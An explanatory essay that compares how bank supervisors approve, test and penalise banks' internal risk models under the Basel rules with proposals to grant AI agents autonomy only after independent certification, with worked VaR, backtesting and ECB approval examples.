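# Approving AI autonomy the way bank supervisors approve internal risk models

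## What bank supervisors approve, and what approving AI autonomy would mean

Under internal model approval, a bank supervisor, the public authority that examines and sanctions banks, lets a bank calculate part of its required capital with a statistical model that the bank runs itself. In return, the bank must compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and people who did not build the model must check it. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would similarly let an AI system act without a person approving each step, but only after someone independent had examined the evidence that it acts reliably. Banks and their supervisors have had almost thirty years of experience, some of it bad, with internal model approval.

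### Capital and the first fixed charges

Most of the money a bank lends is money it owes to someone else. Suppose a bank has lent €100 million, of which €92 million came from depositors and €8 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If borrowers fail to repay €12 million, the shareholders lose all €8 million, and the remaining €4 million falls on the depositors or on the public scheme that insures them. The shareholders' €8 million is the bank's capital, the part of its funding that it does not have to pay back. Banks are said to "hold" capital, but this does not mean they keep it as cash in a vault.

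Regulators set a minimum level of capital for banks because shareholders would often choose less than the public would like. Shareholders keep the profits of good years, limited liability caps their losses in bad ones, and insured depositors have little reason to demand more safety.

The international minimum for bank capital comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that the main financial countries set up at the end of 1974. According to the committee's own history, the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s heightened its members' worry that capital at the big international banks was shrinking while risks grew. They responded with *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually called Basel I. It gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach capital of at least 8% of their "risk-weighted" assets, with each asset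 counted at one of five weights from zero to 100%. A €100 million loan to an ordinary company counted in full, so it required €8 million of capital. The same amount in home mortgages counted at half, because mortgages had caused few losses in most countries, so it required €4 million. Loans to banks in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, counted at a fifth, and loans to OECD governments usually counted at zero.

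The Committee admitted to "broad-brush judgements" in choosing the weights. Loans to a financially sound company and to one close to bankruptcy carried the same charge, so a bank could lend to riskier borrowers at higher interest without needing more capital. The weights also dealt almost entirely with the risk that borrowers fail to repay. They included no common charge for market risk, the risk that the prices of a bank's shares, bonds or currencies move against it.

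### What a risk model predicts

A risk model for a trading portfolio estimates how much today's holdings could lose. The usual summary is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that the portfolio is expected, with a stated probability, not to exceed over a set period.

A bank that keeps its accounts in euros might hold €8 million of shares and €10 million worth of US dollars. It uses past prices to estimate the standard deviation of each holding's daily result, which is roughly the size of a typical daily swing. Estimates of 1% for the shares and 0.6% for the dollars would equal €80,000 and €60,000. If the two holdings move independently, their swings partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the whole portfolio is the square root of 80,000² + 60,000², which is €100,000. If daily results also follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the loss stays below 2.33 standard deviations, or €233,000,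 on 99 days out of 100. That amount is the one-day 99% VaR.

That figure is useful to a supervisor because it can be checked against the bank's actual losses. A loss above €233,000 should occur on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year. Supervisors call each such day an exception and count how many occur. VaR doesn't measure how large the loss on those days will be, so it could be €240,000 or €5 million.

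Nearly every input to the calculation involves judgement. If the shares and the dollars tend to fall together, their swings add up to €140,000 and the VaR is about €326,000, 40% more for the same holdings. If the past prices come from an unusually calm year, the standard deviations will be low, and so will the VaR. The bell curve is also an assumption, and real markets produce very large moves more often than it implies.

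### Banks' own models, 1996 to 2004

In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for market risk. The banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Committee agreed. It issued the final rules in January 1996, to take effect by the end of 1997, and explained them in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996). A bank with an approved model calculates its 99% VaR over ten trading days, and updates it daily. Its required capital is the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the past sixty business days. Banks may estimate the ten-day figure by scaling up the one-day figure, conventionally multiplying it by the square root of ten. For the portfolio above, this gives a ten-day VaR of about €737,000 and, if the VaR holds steady, required capital of about €2.2 million. A bank without an approved model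 uses the regulators' formula, called the standardised approach.

Many banks disliked the multiplier of three, and some argued that their models were precise enough not to need one. The Committee kept it, even for models that supervisors had approved. It explained that extreme price moves are more common than the models assume, correlations can change abruptly, end-of-day positions don't show the risks traders take during the day, and no model adequately captures exceptional events.

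The banks did win a different argument. The 1995 draft would have made them add up their separate VaR figures for shares, currencies, interest rates and commodities, as if large losses in all four would happen together. The final rules let them allow for offsetting movements between these categories, provided that the supervisor was satisfied with how the bank measured correlations. For the example portfolio, this concession reduces the required capital from €3.1 million to €2.2 million.

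Basel II, the successor agreement of June 2004, extended the idea to credit risk and operational risk (losses from causes such as fraud, staff errors and failed systems). Under its internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default, once its supervisor has approved the rating system. *Basel 2 at mid 2006* (2006) describes a foundation version in which the supervisor supplies the other inputs, such as the share of a loan that would be lost in a default. In the advanced version, the bank estimates those too. Regulators still set the formula that turns these estimates into a capital figure. In the introduction to *Basel II* (2004), the Committee says that it "stops short" of accepting the output of banks' full credit risk models, though it did not rule out going further later. It aimed to keep total capital across the system roughly level while giving banks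 an incentive to adopt the more advanced methods.

This extension required supervisors to approve models that are much harder to test. A trading model makes about 250 daily predictions a year. Credit risk models typically predict a year ahead and are based on few defaults. This makes it extremely difficult to backtest them, meaning to compare their predictions with what later happened, as Colliard (2015) notes in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*.

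### Why permission comes with tests and penalties

A bank knows its own positions better than any supervisor can, which is the reason to use the bank's model. This knowledge advantage is also a problem, because the bank gains whenever the model shows less risk.

A bank with the example portfolio might be tempted to understate its VaR, because doing so could cut its required capital by nearly a fifth. In its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), the Basel Committee points out that, under the bell curve, covering 97% of days takes only 1.88 standard deviations, against 2.33 for 99%. If the bank reported a VaR of €188,000 instead of €233,000, it would need about €1.8 million of capital instead of €2.2 million. Supervisors would see seven or eight exceptions in an average year instead of two or three, but an honest bank could have a similar number in an unlucky year.

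Colliard calls this a "hidden model" problem and distinguishes it from honest error. In his analysis, the bank knows which risk model is right and the regulator does not. Because the bank's capital is fixed, reporting a more optimistic model lets it lend more. He shows that the regulator can in principle remove the incentive to misreport by penalizing the bank when its losses turn out to be improbable under the model it reported. The 1996 rules follow the same logic. A supervisor who sees too many exceptions can raise the multiplier above three and, in the worst cases, forbid the bank to use the model.

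The logic weakens when models differ only in their predictions of rare, very large losses. Only such a loss can show which model was right, and by then the bank has failed and has no money left to pay a penalty. Colliard considers the possible solutions, all of which have drawbacks. The regulator could require so much capital that every bank would survive to pay its penalty, or could reward banks for reporting pessimistic models. It could also promise to rescue failing banks that had reported cautiously and let the others fail, but few governments could be trusted to keep that promise.

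He also offers a way to distinguish strategic modelling from error. Honest mistakes should not depend on how strict the capital rules are. If banks' models become more optimistic when regulators raise capital requirements, someone is probably choosing the models for the results they produce.

Leitner and Yilmaz (2019), in *Regulating a model*, study a bank that can build several models and choose which ones to show its supervisor. The supervisor can find the others by monitoring the bank, but the bank responds by producing less information in the first place, which limits the benefit of closer monitoring. Leitner and Yilmaz still find heavy monitoring worthwhile when the bank's private gain from the extra information is either large enough or small enough.

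### Letting an AI system act alone

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as changing a file or making a payment, as well as answering questions. In the simplest version of the approval idea, a person at first approves every action the agent takes. Someone independent of those who built the agent and those who want to use it then examines the record and runs tests. If the evidence is good enough, the agent receives a permitted scope, which is the set of tasks, tools, data and limits within which it may act without asking. The scope can widen with more good evidence or shrink after bad results.

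Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices. For three months, a clerk approves each payment. After an independent check, the agent may pay invoices below €500 to existing suppliers on its own, while the clerk still approves larger payments and payments to new suppliers. The approval increases the agent's autonomy, meaning what it may do without a person approving it first, even if the agent is no better at its job than it was the day before.

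Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their framework on this separation, treating autonomy as a design decision that developers can make independently of an agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only operate a calculator has a lot if it runs unattended all day. On this view, a higher score on a capability test does not by itself justify a wider scope. They also suggest that a third party could issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. This third party would resemble a certifier, an organisation independent of the developer and user that tests a system and attests to the result.

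Bank supervisors have started to think in these terms. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's term for what most people call AI, and follows a recent executive order. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down what a system is for, which data it may access, which actions it may take and when a person must step in. The OCC distinguishes between having a person approve an action beforehand and having a person monitor the system and intervene if needed. It also suggests that banks may classify their uses of AI more by the consequences of failure and how much agency they hand over than by technical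 sophistication.

That is very close to a permitted scope, but the framework creates no enforceable requirements. US guidance on model risk management, which covers how a firm builds, uses, checks and retires its models, doesn't fill the gap. The OCC and two other US agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin says the new version excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

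An organisation without an approval step may end up with autonomous systems anyway. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect AI to take over higher and higher functions "by stealth", because it saves money and performs well. They doubt that it can be confined to advice for long. As people come to trust and depend on the system, they may have no alternative to accepting its recommendations, in which case it is effectively making the decisions without anyone having approved the change.

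### The builder, the user, the validator and the supervisor

Both arrangements depend on keeping four roles apart.

| Role | In a bank | In an AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The bank's quantitative analysts, or a software vendor | The company that trains the model, often with another firm that turns it into an agent |
| User | Trading desks, lending departments and the staff who calculate capital | The organisation that puts the agent to work |
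| Validator | A separate team in the bank, or outside specialists | An internal testing team, or an outside certifier |
| Supervisor | The national bank supervisor | Varies by country and sector; for many uses, no authority that gives permission in advance |

In validation, people who did not build a model check that it is sound and fit for its use. These validators commonly work for the same bank as the model's builders and users, which is a weakness. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* therefore calls for more than a separate team. It describes "effective challenge" as the work of people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Internal auditors, where they take part, assess whether this process works but do not validate the models themselves.

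In an AI deployment, the builder and the user are usually different companies, and the user may know little about why the system behaves as it does. Banks have faced a milder form of this problem when they buy models from vendors, who may withhold the code, the data or the method. Even though they are separate, the builder and the user both gain from a lenient assessment, much as a bank gains from a low VaR, because an agent that can work unattended increases the builder's sales and saves the user wages.

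How much the banking record can teach about AI depends first on what the supervisor approves. A bank that fails to get its model approved may still hold the same shares and dollars, with capital set by the standardised approach. Refusing an AI system autonomy would stop it from acting alone at all, so the decision carries more weight. The comparison also depends on what anyone would count to test the system. A VaR model gives a loss figure each day, and people can count how often the next day's loss exceeds it, but an agent that pays invoices makes no such forecast. Finally, it matters who checks the system, who pays them, and whether they can see enough of the system to judge it.

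A bank whose model fails faces a higher multiplier or goes back to the standardised approach, and its capital absorbs losses in the meantime. The equivalent fallback for an AI system is to have a person approve each action again, which works only if the organisation still employs people who know how to do the job. The approval itself would not set money aside for the damage done before then.

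## How a bank gets permission to use its own risk model

Suppose a large bank in the euro area wants to use its own risk model for its mortgages. The standardised approach gives these mortgages risk-weighted assets of €10 billion, while the bank's model gives €7 billion. Banks must hold capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, so permission to use the model would cut the required capital from €800 million to €560 million. This ignores the output floor, a lower limit on model-based capital. The bank applies to the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the area's largest banks.

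### Preparing the application

Before a bank applies, it must have used its ratings internally for three years, according to *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a summary of the ECB's guidance by the consultancy Management Solutions. The bank must also have tested the computer systems that will run the model and fixed the faults it knows about, and its internal auditors must have checked that the model complies with the rules.

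Much of the application file is the bank's assessment of its own work. The Central Bank of Ireland, for example, asks for an implementation plan, the date the bank's governing bodies approved the rating system, and self-assessments against EU law, the ECB's guide and several sets of EU guidelines. The guidelines cover matters such as when a borrower counts as having defaulted and how to estimate losses in a recession.

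The bank's validators supply evidence on how the model performs. For mortgages, they compare predicted defaults with actual ones, check how well the model separates safer borrowers from riskier ones, and track how often staff override its ratings. For trading models, chapter MAR30 of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires tests of whether assumptions, such as a bell-curve distribution, understate risk. Validators must also run the model on hypothetical portfolios, perhaps one concentrated in a single company's bonds, to see whether it captures the risk.

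A bank with a trading model also needs enough skilled people on the trading floor and in risk control and audit. Risk controllers who are independent of the traders must report every day to a manager senior enough to make traders cut their positions. Senior managers must review stress tests, which estimate losses under extreme conditions, at least once a month. The supervisor must also be satisfied that the model has a record of reasonable accuracy, and may insist on monitoring how it runs for a while before the bank can use it to calculate capital requirements.

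Such a record is hard to build for loans that rarely default. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) allows banks to apply anyway under the ratings-based approach. They can pool data with other banks, merge similar rating grades, or use the top of the plausible range for the probability of default. If backtesting still gives no strong evidence that the model predicts well, the bank and its supervisor may rely on a review of how the bank developed it and on comparisons with other estimates, so a supervisor can approve a model tested against few actual defaults.

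A bank that uses a vendor's model must still show that it understands the model thoroughly, and should review the model's performance on its own loans at least once a year. The less the vendor discloses, the more the bank has to rely on comparing the model's results with other models and with actual losses.

### The investigation and the decision

Under the timetable in the ECB's *Internal model investigations*, the bank confirms its application date at least four months ahead and sends a preliminary package at least two months ahead. If the bank belongs to a group operating in several EU countries, the supervisors involved follow a common procedure for checking that the application is complete and reaching a joint decision.

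A team of investigators then examines the model, usually at the bank. They look at the loans it covers, the data behind it, the computer systems, and how the bank uses it to set prices and make decisions. They also evaluate how well it predicts losses, including under past and hypothetical market conditions. Supervisors call the deficiencies they identify "findings", which range from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact). Supervisors then draft a decision. The ECB's Supervisory Board must endorse it, and it takes effect if the ECB's Governing Council does not object.

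Approval often comes with conditions, which the ECB defines in its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). A limitation restricts where the bank may use the model or changes the model's results, for example by raising one of its estimates. An obligation requires the bank to correct a fault by a deadline but lets it use the model in the meantime. The ECB may revoke its permission if the bank breaches a limitation or misses an obligation's deadline. It can also make recommendations, which have no legal force.

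If the ECB refuses or revokes permission, the bank must use the standardised approach, and the mortgages in the example require €800 million of capital again. Supervisors can also replace one part of a model. A bank that cannot properly estimate its losses on defaulted loans may have to use the supervisor's figure, where one exists, while keeping its own estimates of how often borrowers default.

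### The use test

The bank must also pass a use test, which requires the ratings and loss estimates it shows its supervisor to play an essential part in how it runs its business. The Basel Committee explains that a bank that uses these estimates only to calculate its capital requirement may try to make them low rather than accurate. If the bank also uses them to approve and price loans, it has a commercial reason to get them right.

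Suppose the mortgage model predicts that 0.5% of a group of borrowers will default within a year. The supervisor would look for that estimate, or one clearly derived from it, in the bank's lending decisions, interest rates, limits and reports to management. If the lending department used 1.5% instead, the bank would have to explain why.

Some differences are legitimate. Accounting rules may require a different estimate, and capital rules sometimes impose a minimum that the bank would not use when setting prices. The supervisor judges the bank's practices as a whole, so a bank that falls short in one process can still pass. For trading models, the committee expects the capital model and the bank's everyday risk model to share a core design and cover the same risk factors, such as interest rates and share prices.

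The use test is less helpful when the people using the model also prefer low risk estimates. For instance, a lending manager whose bonus depends on the volume of new loans may welcome a model that makes borrowers look safer than they are. Using the model in the business then adds to the pressure the capital rules already create to keep estimates low.

### Re-examining approved models

From 2016 to 2021 the ECB re-examined banks' internal risk models, nearly all of which supervisors had already approved. The project, called the Targeted Review of Internal Models, involved 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and produced more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them in the two most severe grades. At its end, it was the largest project the ECB's banking supervisors had carried out with their national counterparts.

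The problems were widespread. Of the investigations that reviewed estimates of the loss after a default in models for households and small businesses, 95% raised at least one severe finding about those estimates. For estimates of the probability of default in such models, the figure was 67%. About 60% of market risk investigations raised a severe finding about how the bank calculated VaR, including a version based on a period of market stress.

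The ECB nevertheless concluded that banks could continue to use their models, with limitations where necessary. It attributed some findings to unclear rules or to earlier differences in how national supervisors interpreted them, so not all 5,800 findings were modelling mistakes. For credit risk, it selected models that covered large exposures or seemed to perform poorly, so the share with severe faults may have been lower among the models it didn't investigate.

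The ECB estimated that the limitations it imposed, together with the model changes it approved during the review, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the 8% minimum capital requirement, banks would need €22 billion more capital. The median bank's ratio of highest-quality capital to risk-weighted assets fell by 0.51 percentage points.

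Correcting the models took longer. Only a quarter of the obligations had deadlines of less than a year, so where a fault made capital too low, the ECB immediately imposed a limitation or required a more conservative calculation.

### Changing an approved model

Banks revise their models when they get new data or when the rules change. In the EU, a bank needs its supervisor's approval for a material change to a model, or for a material extension, such as using it for additional loans. It only has to notify the supervisor of smaller changes and extensions. For trading models, the Basel Committee requires approval before any significant change.

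Requests from banks came to dominate the supervisors' work. The ECB carried out 74 on-site model investigations in 2025, more than 90% of them after requests for a first approval or a material change (ECB, 2026). In *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025), the ECB called its approach to models largely reactive and said it wanted to spend more time on areas of concern and possible blind spots. Banks had to maintain both the old and new versions of a model while they waited for a decision.

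Since October 2026, a bank has been able to introduce a material change to a credit risk model shortly after submitting a complete application. The bank's internal control function must credibly confirm that the new version complies with the rules, and the bank must be ready to use it within three months of the decision. The ECB can examine the model in detail afterwards, but may still insist on investigating sensitive cases first.

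The ECB limits the bank's gain in the meantime by setting a floor at 98% of the previous requirement. Suppose a revision to the mortgage model would cut risk-weighted assets from €7 billion to €6 billion. Until an on-site investigation takes place, the bank must use at least €6.86 billion, so its required capital falls by about €11 million instead of €80 million. If the bank extends a model to new loans, the floor allows no reduction.

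The floor removes most of the reward for introducing a model that understates risk. It offers less protection if the old model already understated the risk or if the loans have since become riskier. The quick approval also depends on the bank's own control staff, and the targeted review found many weaknesses in internal validation and in how banks managed model changes. The ECB argues that the models and the control functions have improved substantially since then.

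Fewer changes may need approval. In March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules for EU banks, proposed new criteria for deciding which changes to credit models are material, and it expects significantly fewer to qualify (EBA, 2026). According to the consultancy iason, the thresholds include a 1.5% fall in a bank's total risk-weighted assets or a 15% fall in those of the portfolio concerned.

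The €1 billion reduction in the example is about 14% of the mortgage portfolio's risk-weighted assets, just under the second threshold. At a bank with a total of €50 billion, the change would still be material because it cuts the total by 2%. At a bank with a total of €100 billion, the cut would be only 1%, and the change might not need approval unless it was fundamental enough to count as material for other reasons. The EBA says in *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026) that it sent the draft to the European Commission for adoption.

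### Approval desk by desk

Under the current Basel standard for market risk, a supervisor approves internal models for individual trading desks. A desk is a group of traders with a defined business, such as trading European government bonds. The supervisor can withdraw permission for one desk without affecting the bank's other approved desks. The standard also replaces VaR with expected shortfall as the basis for capital. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, so it reflects how large those losses are. Banks still use VaR for backtesting.

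The bank nominates the desks it wants approved and must explain its choices in writing. It may not leave out a desk just because the standardised approach would require less capital. A desk it leaves out must wait at least a year before it can use the model. To win approval, the bank must provide a year of results from two tests, backtesting and profit-and-loss attribution.

After approval, the bank updates both tests every quarter. A desk must use the standardised approach if it records more than 12 exceptions in a year against its 99% VaR, or more than 30 against its 97.5% VaR. If less than 10% of the bank's market risk capital comes from desks that pass the tests, none of its desks may use internal models.

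A bank with approved models must also calculate the standardised charge for every desk at least once a month, according to Management Solutions' *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*. If a desk loses its approval, the bank then has a recent capital figure to use instead. A certifier could likewise withdraw an AI system's permission for one task without changing its other permissions.

### The profit-and-loss attribution test

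Backtesting concentrates on the few days when a loss exceeds the VaR, so a model can leave out an important source of risk and still produce an acceptable number of exceptions. Suppose a desk trades share options, whose value depends on the share price and on how much investors expect that price to fluctuate. The risk model tracks only the share price and gives a VaR of €5 million. One day the share price stays the same but expected fluctuations change, and the desk loses €2 million. The model cannot explain any of this loss, but the day does not count as an exception.

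The attribution test can reveal such omissions. Chapter MAR32 of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires the bank to calculate two profit and loss figures for each desk on each trading day. For the hypothetical profit and loss, the bank revalues the desk's positions from the end of the previous day at the current day's prices, using the same pricing models as in its reported results. It leaves out fees and any trades made during the day. For the risk-theoretical profit and loss, the bank uses the risk model's pricing engine, which may omit some risk factors or simplify the valuation of complicated products.

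Both calculations use actual price movements, so neither is a forecast. On the day described above, the hypothetical result would be a loss of €2 million and the risk-theoretical result would be zero. The test uses two statistics to compare the two series over the latest 250 trading days.

The Spearman correlation measures how well the good and bad days in the two series match. The bank ranks the 250 days from worst result to best in each series, then calculates the correlation between the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means that the days fall in the same order in both series, while a value near zero means that the two rankings are nearly unrelated.

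The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares how often gains and losses of each size occur in the two series. For each value, the bank calculates the share of days in each series with a result at or below it. The statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If, over 250 days, the desk lost at least €1 million on 60 days according to the hypothetical results but on 35 according to the risk model, the difference at that value would be 25/250, or 0.10.

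| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | Consequence for the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | And below 0.09 | May use the internal model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | May use the internal model, with a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | Or above 0.12 | Must use the standardised approach |

The test needs both statistics. If the risk model always shows exactly half the true gain or loss, the ranks match perfectly and the correlation is 1, but the model understates how often large gains and losses occur. If the results follow a bell curve, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is about 0.16, which puts the desk in the red zone.

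The opposite can happen when a desk holds shares in one airline and the model represents them with an index of airline shares. If the index fluctuates about as much as the shares, the two distributions may look almost identical, and backtesting may find a normal number of exceptions. But the index and the shares often rise and fall on different days, so the correlation can be low enough to fail the desk.

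A desk can pass both tests with a model that understates risk by 20%. If every risk-theoretical result is 20% too small, the correlation is still 1 and, if results follow a bell curve, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is only about 0.05. A VaR that is also 20% too low would produce seven or eight exceptions in an average year, within the desk's limit of 12. A bank whose overall model had the same fault would probably face a higher multiplier, because the bank-wide test is stricter.

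The attribution test is also a weak check on how well the bank has predicted future price movements. A model that relies on data from an unusually calm year may value today's positions perfectly and still give too low a VaR. Backtesting is better at detecting that fault. Neither test is likely to reveal a missing risk factor that barely moved during the test year.

Small differences in data can distort the results. For example, a bank's risk department might record prices at a different time of day from its traders. The bank may correct for this by using the traders' data in the risk model's calculation, as long as it documents and justifies the change, but it may not adjust the traders' data to match the risk model.

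A desk in the red zone can regain eligibility only if it reaches the green zone and has stayed within its exception limits over the previous 12 months. In very rare cases, such as a severe market crisis affecting several banks, a supervisor may let failing desks keep using their models while the bank updates them.

### Where model approval stands in late 2026

In the EU, most of the capital that banks hold against credit risk still depends on internal models. The ECB (2025) reports that in June 2024 the banks it supervises directly used them to calculate about 60% of their credit risk-weighted assets, or roughly €3.7 trillion. EU law now lets a bank seek approval for one class of loans at a time. It no longer lets banks use models for shareholdings outside the trading book, or their own estimates of the loss after default for loans to other banks and large companies. The ECB also encourages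 banks to give up models for portfolios that are small or have little representative data.

In July 2025 the ECB revised its guide to internal models and added a section on machine learning, meaning methods that find complex patterns in large amounts of data. The ECB expects banks to be able to explain these models adequately and to show that they perform well enough to justify their complexity. Validators should test the models on data the developers did not use, including data from other periods, and check whether random choices in training affect the results. According to Management Solutions, banks should also record details such as the order of the training data so others can reproduce the model.

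At least once a year, the bank should examine the tools it uses to explain a machine-learning model, because these tools are often models themselves and have their own limitations. These expectations apply to models that calculate capital requirements, so they are not a procedure for approving an AI agent. The guide is also not legally binding, as the ECB (2026) stressed when it reviewed its supervisory publications in June 2026. That month's update to the guide removed a section on one credit risk estimate but kept the expectations on machine learning.

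The EU has been slower to introduce the new approach to market risk. The European Commission postponed it first to the start of 2026 and then to the start of 2027. Under that timetable, banks with approved VaR models still use them to calculate market risk capital in late 2026, although some banks have already applied to use models built for the new approach. The ECB's guide has separate chapters for the old and new models.

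The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has also chosen to approve market risk models desk by desk. The PRA found that respondents to its consultation generally supported the new approach. In July 2025, it proposed applying most of the new Basel rules from January 2027 and the rules for market risk models a year later.

US regulators have been more sceptical of credit risk models. The largest American banks calculate their capital ratios with both their own models and a standardised approach, and the stricter result applies. In July 2023 the banking agencies proposed to stop banks using their own models for credit risk, but to keep allowing them for market risk, with approval for each trading desk. Banks objected strongly to the overall package, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced plans to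 rewrite it. Regulators in both the US and Europe have repeatedly changed their plans, so earlier timetables are a poor guide to when the remaining rules will take effect.

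## Counting exceptions: the backtest and its error rates

Once a bank is allowed to use a VaR model, the multiplier on its capital depends on how many exceptions the model records in a year. An accurate model should record two or three. Luck has a large effect on such small numbers, so any limit on exceptions will fail some accurate models and pass some bad ones. The Basel Committee knew this when it designed the test in 1996.

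### What the bank compares

Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the latest 12 months, about 250 trading days. It tests the one-day VaR, even though its capital depends on the ten-day figure. The Basel Committee reasoned that large banks change their positions so much in ten days that a ten-day result is a poor test of a forecast made for the original holdings.

A bank's actual daily result includes fees and the gains and losses from trades made that day, but the model covers only the previous evening's positions. Fee income can hide a loss that the model should have predicted, and a bad trade at noon can cause an exception that has nothing to do with the model. In 1996 the Committee therefore urged banks to develop two tests, one using actual results and one using the hypothetical results of unchanged positions, and let national supervisors decide how much weight to give each.

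The current Basel Committee standard is stricter. It requires both counts, excluding fees, and uses the higher one. A day on which the bank cannot calculate its result or its VaR also counts as an exception, so a bank cannot avoid an exception by losing that day's data.

### How many exceptions an accurate model produces

Suppose the 99% VaR is accurate and an exception on one day makes an exception on another day neither more nor less likely. The number of exceptions then follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly x exceptions in 250 days is:

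P(x) = [250! / (x! × (250 − x)!)] × 0.01ˣ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ˣ

The last two terms give the probability of one particular sequence of days with x exceptions, and the fraction gives the number of such sequences. A year with no exceptions can happen in only one way, with probability 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. A single exception could fall on any of the 250 days, and these sequences together have a probability of 20.5%. The probabilities of two, three and four exceptions are 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%.

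An accurate model averages 250 × 0.01, or 2.5, exceptions a year, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. It has four or fewer exceptions in 89.2% of years and five or more in the other 10.8%. Among 20 banks with accurate models, about two would have at least five exceptions in a typical year.

### Rejecting good models and accepting bad ones

A supervisor who rejects an accurate model makes what statisticians call a type 1 error. Accepting an inaccurate model is a type 2 error. The Basel Committee calculated both for models whose VaR really covers 98%, 97%, 96% or 95% of days. Its figures for three possible cut-offs show the trade-off:

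| Supervisor rejects a model with | Accurate model rejected | 98% model accepted | 97% model accepted | 95% model accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more exceptions | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A cut-off of five exceptions rejects most models with 97% coverage, but also about one accurate model in nine. Raising the cut-off to ten almost eliminates rejections of accurate models, but it accepts more than three-quarters of the models with 97% coverage, whose VaR is nearly a fifth too low assuming a normal distribution.

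The newer limit of 12 exceptions for individual trading desks is lenient. By the Committee's figures, a model with 97% coverage would stay within it 96% of the time, and one with 95% coverage about half the time.

### Three zones and a rising multiplier

Because no single cut-off kept both errors low, the Committee chose two and treated the results between them as inconclusive. The middle zone, called yellow in the 1996 text and amber in the current standard, begins at five exceptions. Five is the lowest count for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many exceptions or fewer; the probability is 95.9%. The red zone begins at ten, where this probability reaches 99.99%.

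| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Addition in 1996 | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier in the current standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | None | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 0.40 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 0.50 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 0.65 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 0.85 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Today's multipliers are half as large because they apply to a different figure, expected shortfall under stressed market conditions. The penalties have hardly changed in proportion to the multipliers. Five exceptions still raise the multiplier by 13%, and ten raise it by a third.

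The additions are meant to bring a faulty model back to 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. If results follow a bell curve, the 99% VaR is about 1.13 times the 98% VaR, so a multiplier of three needs to rise by about 0.40. The Committee says that concern about extreme market moves also influenced its choice of numbers, but the bell-curve calculation comes within 0.03 of every addition in the table, so that influence is hard to see.

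The additions also remove most of the reward for understating risk. The bank that reports a VaR of €188,000 when the accurate figure is €233,000 has 97% coverage. If supervisors always apply the additions, its multiplier will average about 3.64, compared with 3.05 for a bank with an accurate model. Its required capital will average about €2.16 million instead of €2.25 million, a saving of 4%. Without the additions, it would save 19%. This calculation ignores both the benefit to the bank of the delay before exceptions affect the multiplier and the risk to the bank that the supervisor will forbid the model.

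### Who has to explain the exceptions

In the amber zone, the 1996 rules let the supervisor waive the increase in the multiplier, but only if the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound.

The probabilities give some support to this presumption. A model with 98% coverage is about two and a half times as likely as an accurate one to have exactly five exceptions. At nine exceptions the evidence is far stronger, because an accurate model has that many about once in a thousand years, while a 97% model does in more than one year in ten. The bank also has the evidence that could settle the matter, since it can break the results down by trading unit to find where the losses arose, test its VaR at other confidence levels, and explain each exception from its records. If the supervisor had to prove a fault, a bank could protect a bad model by explaining as little as possible.

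The Committee sorted the possible explanations into four classes:

| Explanation | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its data are broken | An overseas office reports its positions incorrectly, or a computer divides by 250 when it should divide by 225 | Raise the multiplier and have the bank correct the fault; in severe cases, consider forbidding the model |
| The model is too imprecise | It leaves out the gap between two interest rates | Raise the multiplier if the model is more prone to this than others |
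| Bad luck, or markets behaved unexpectedly | Prices moved more than past data suggested, or stopped moving together | The supervisor may decide not to raise the multiplier |
| Trading during the day | Traders took a new position and lost money on it | Consider raising the multiplier, even though the model may be sound |

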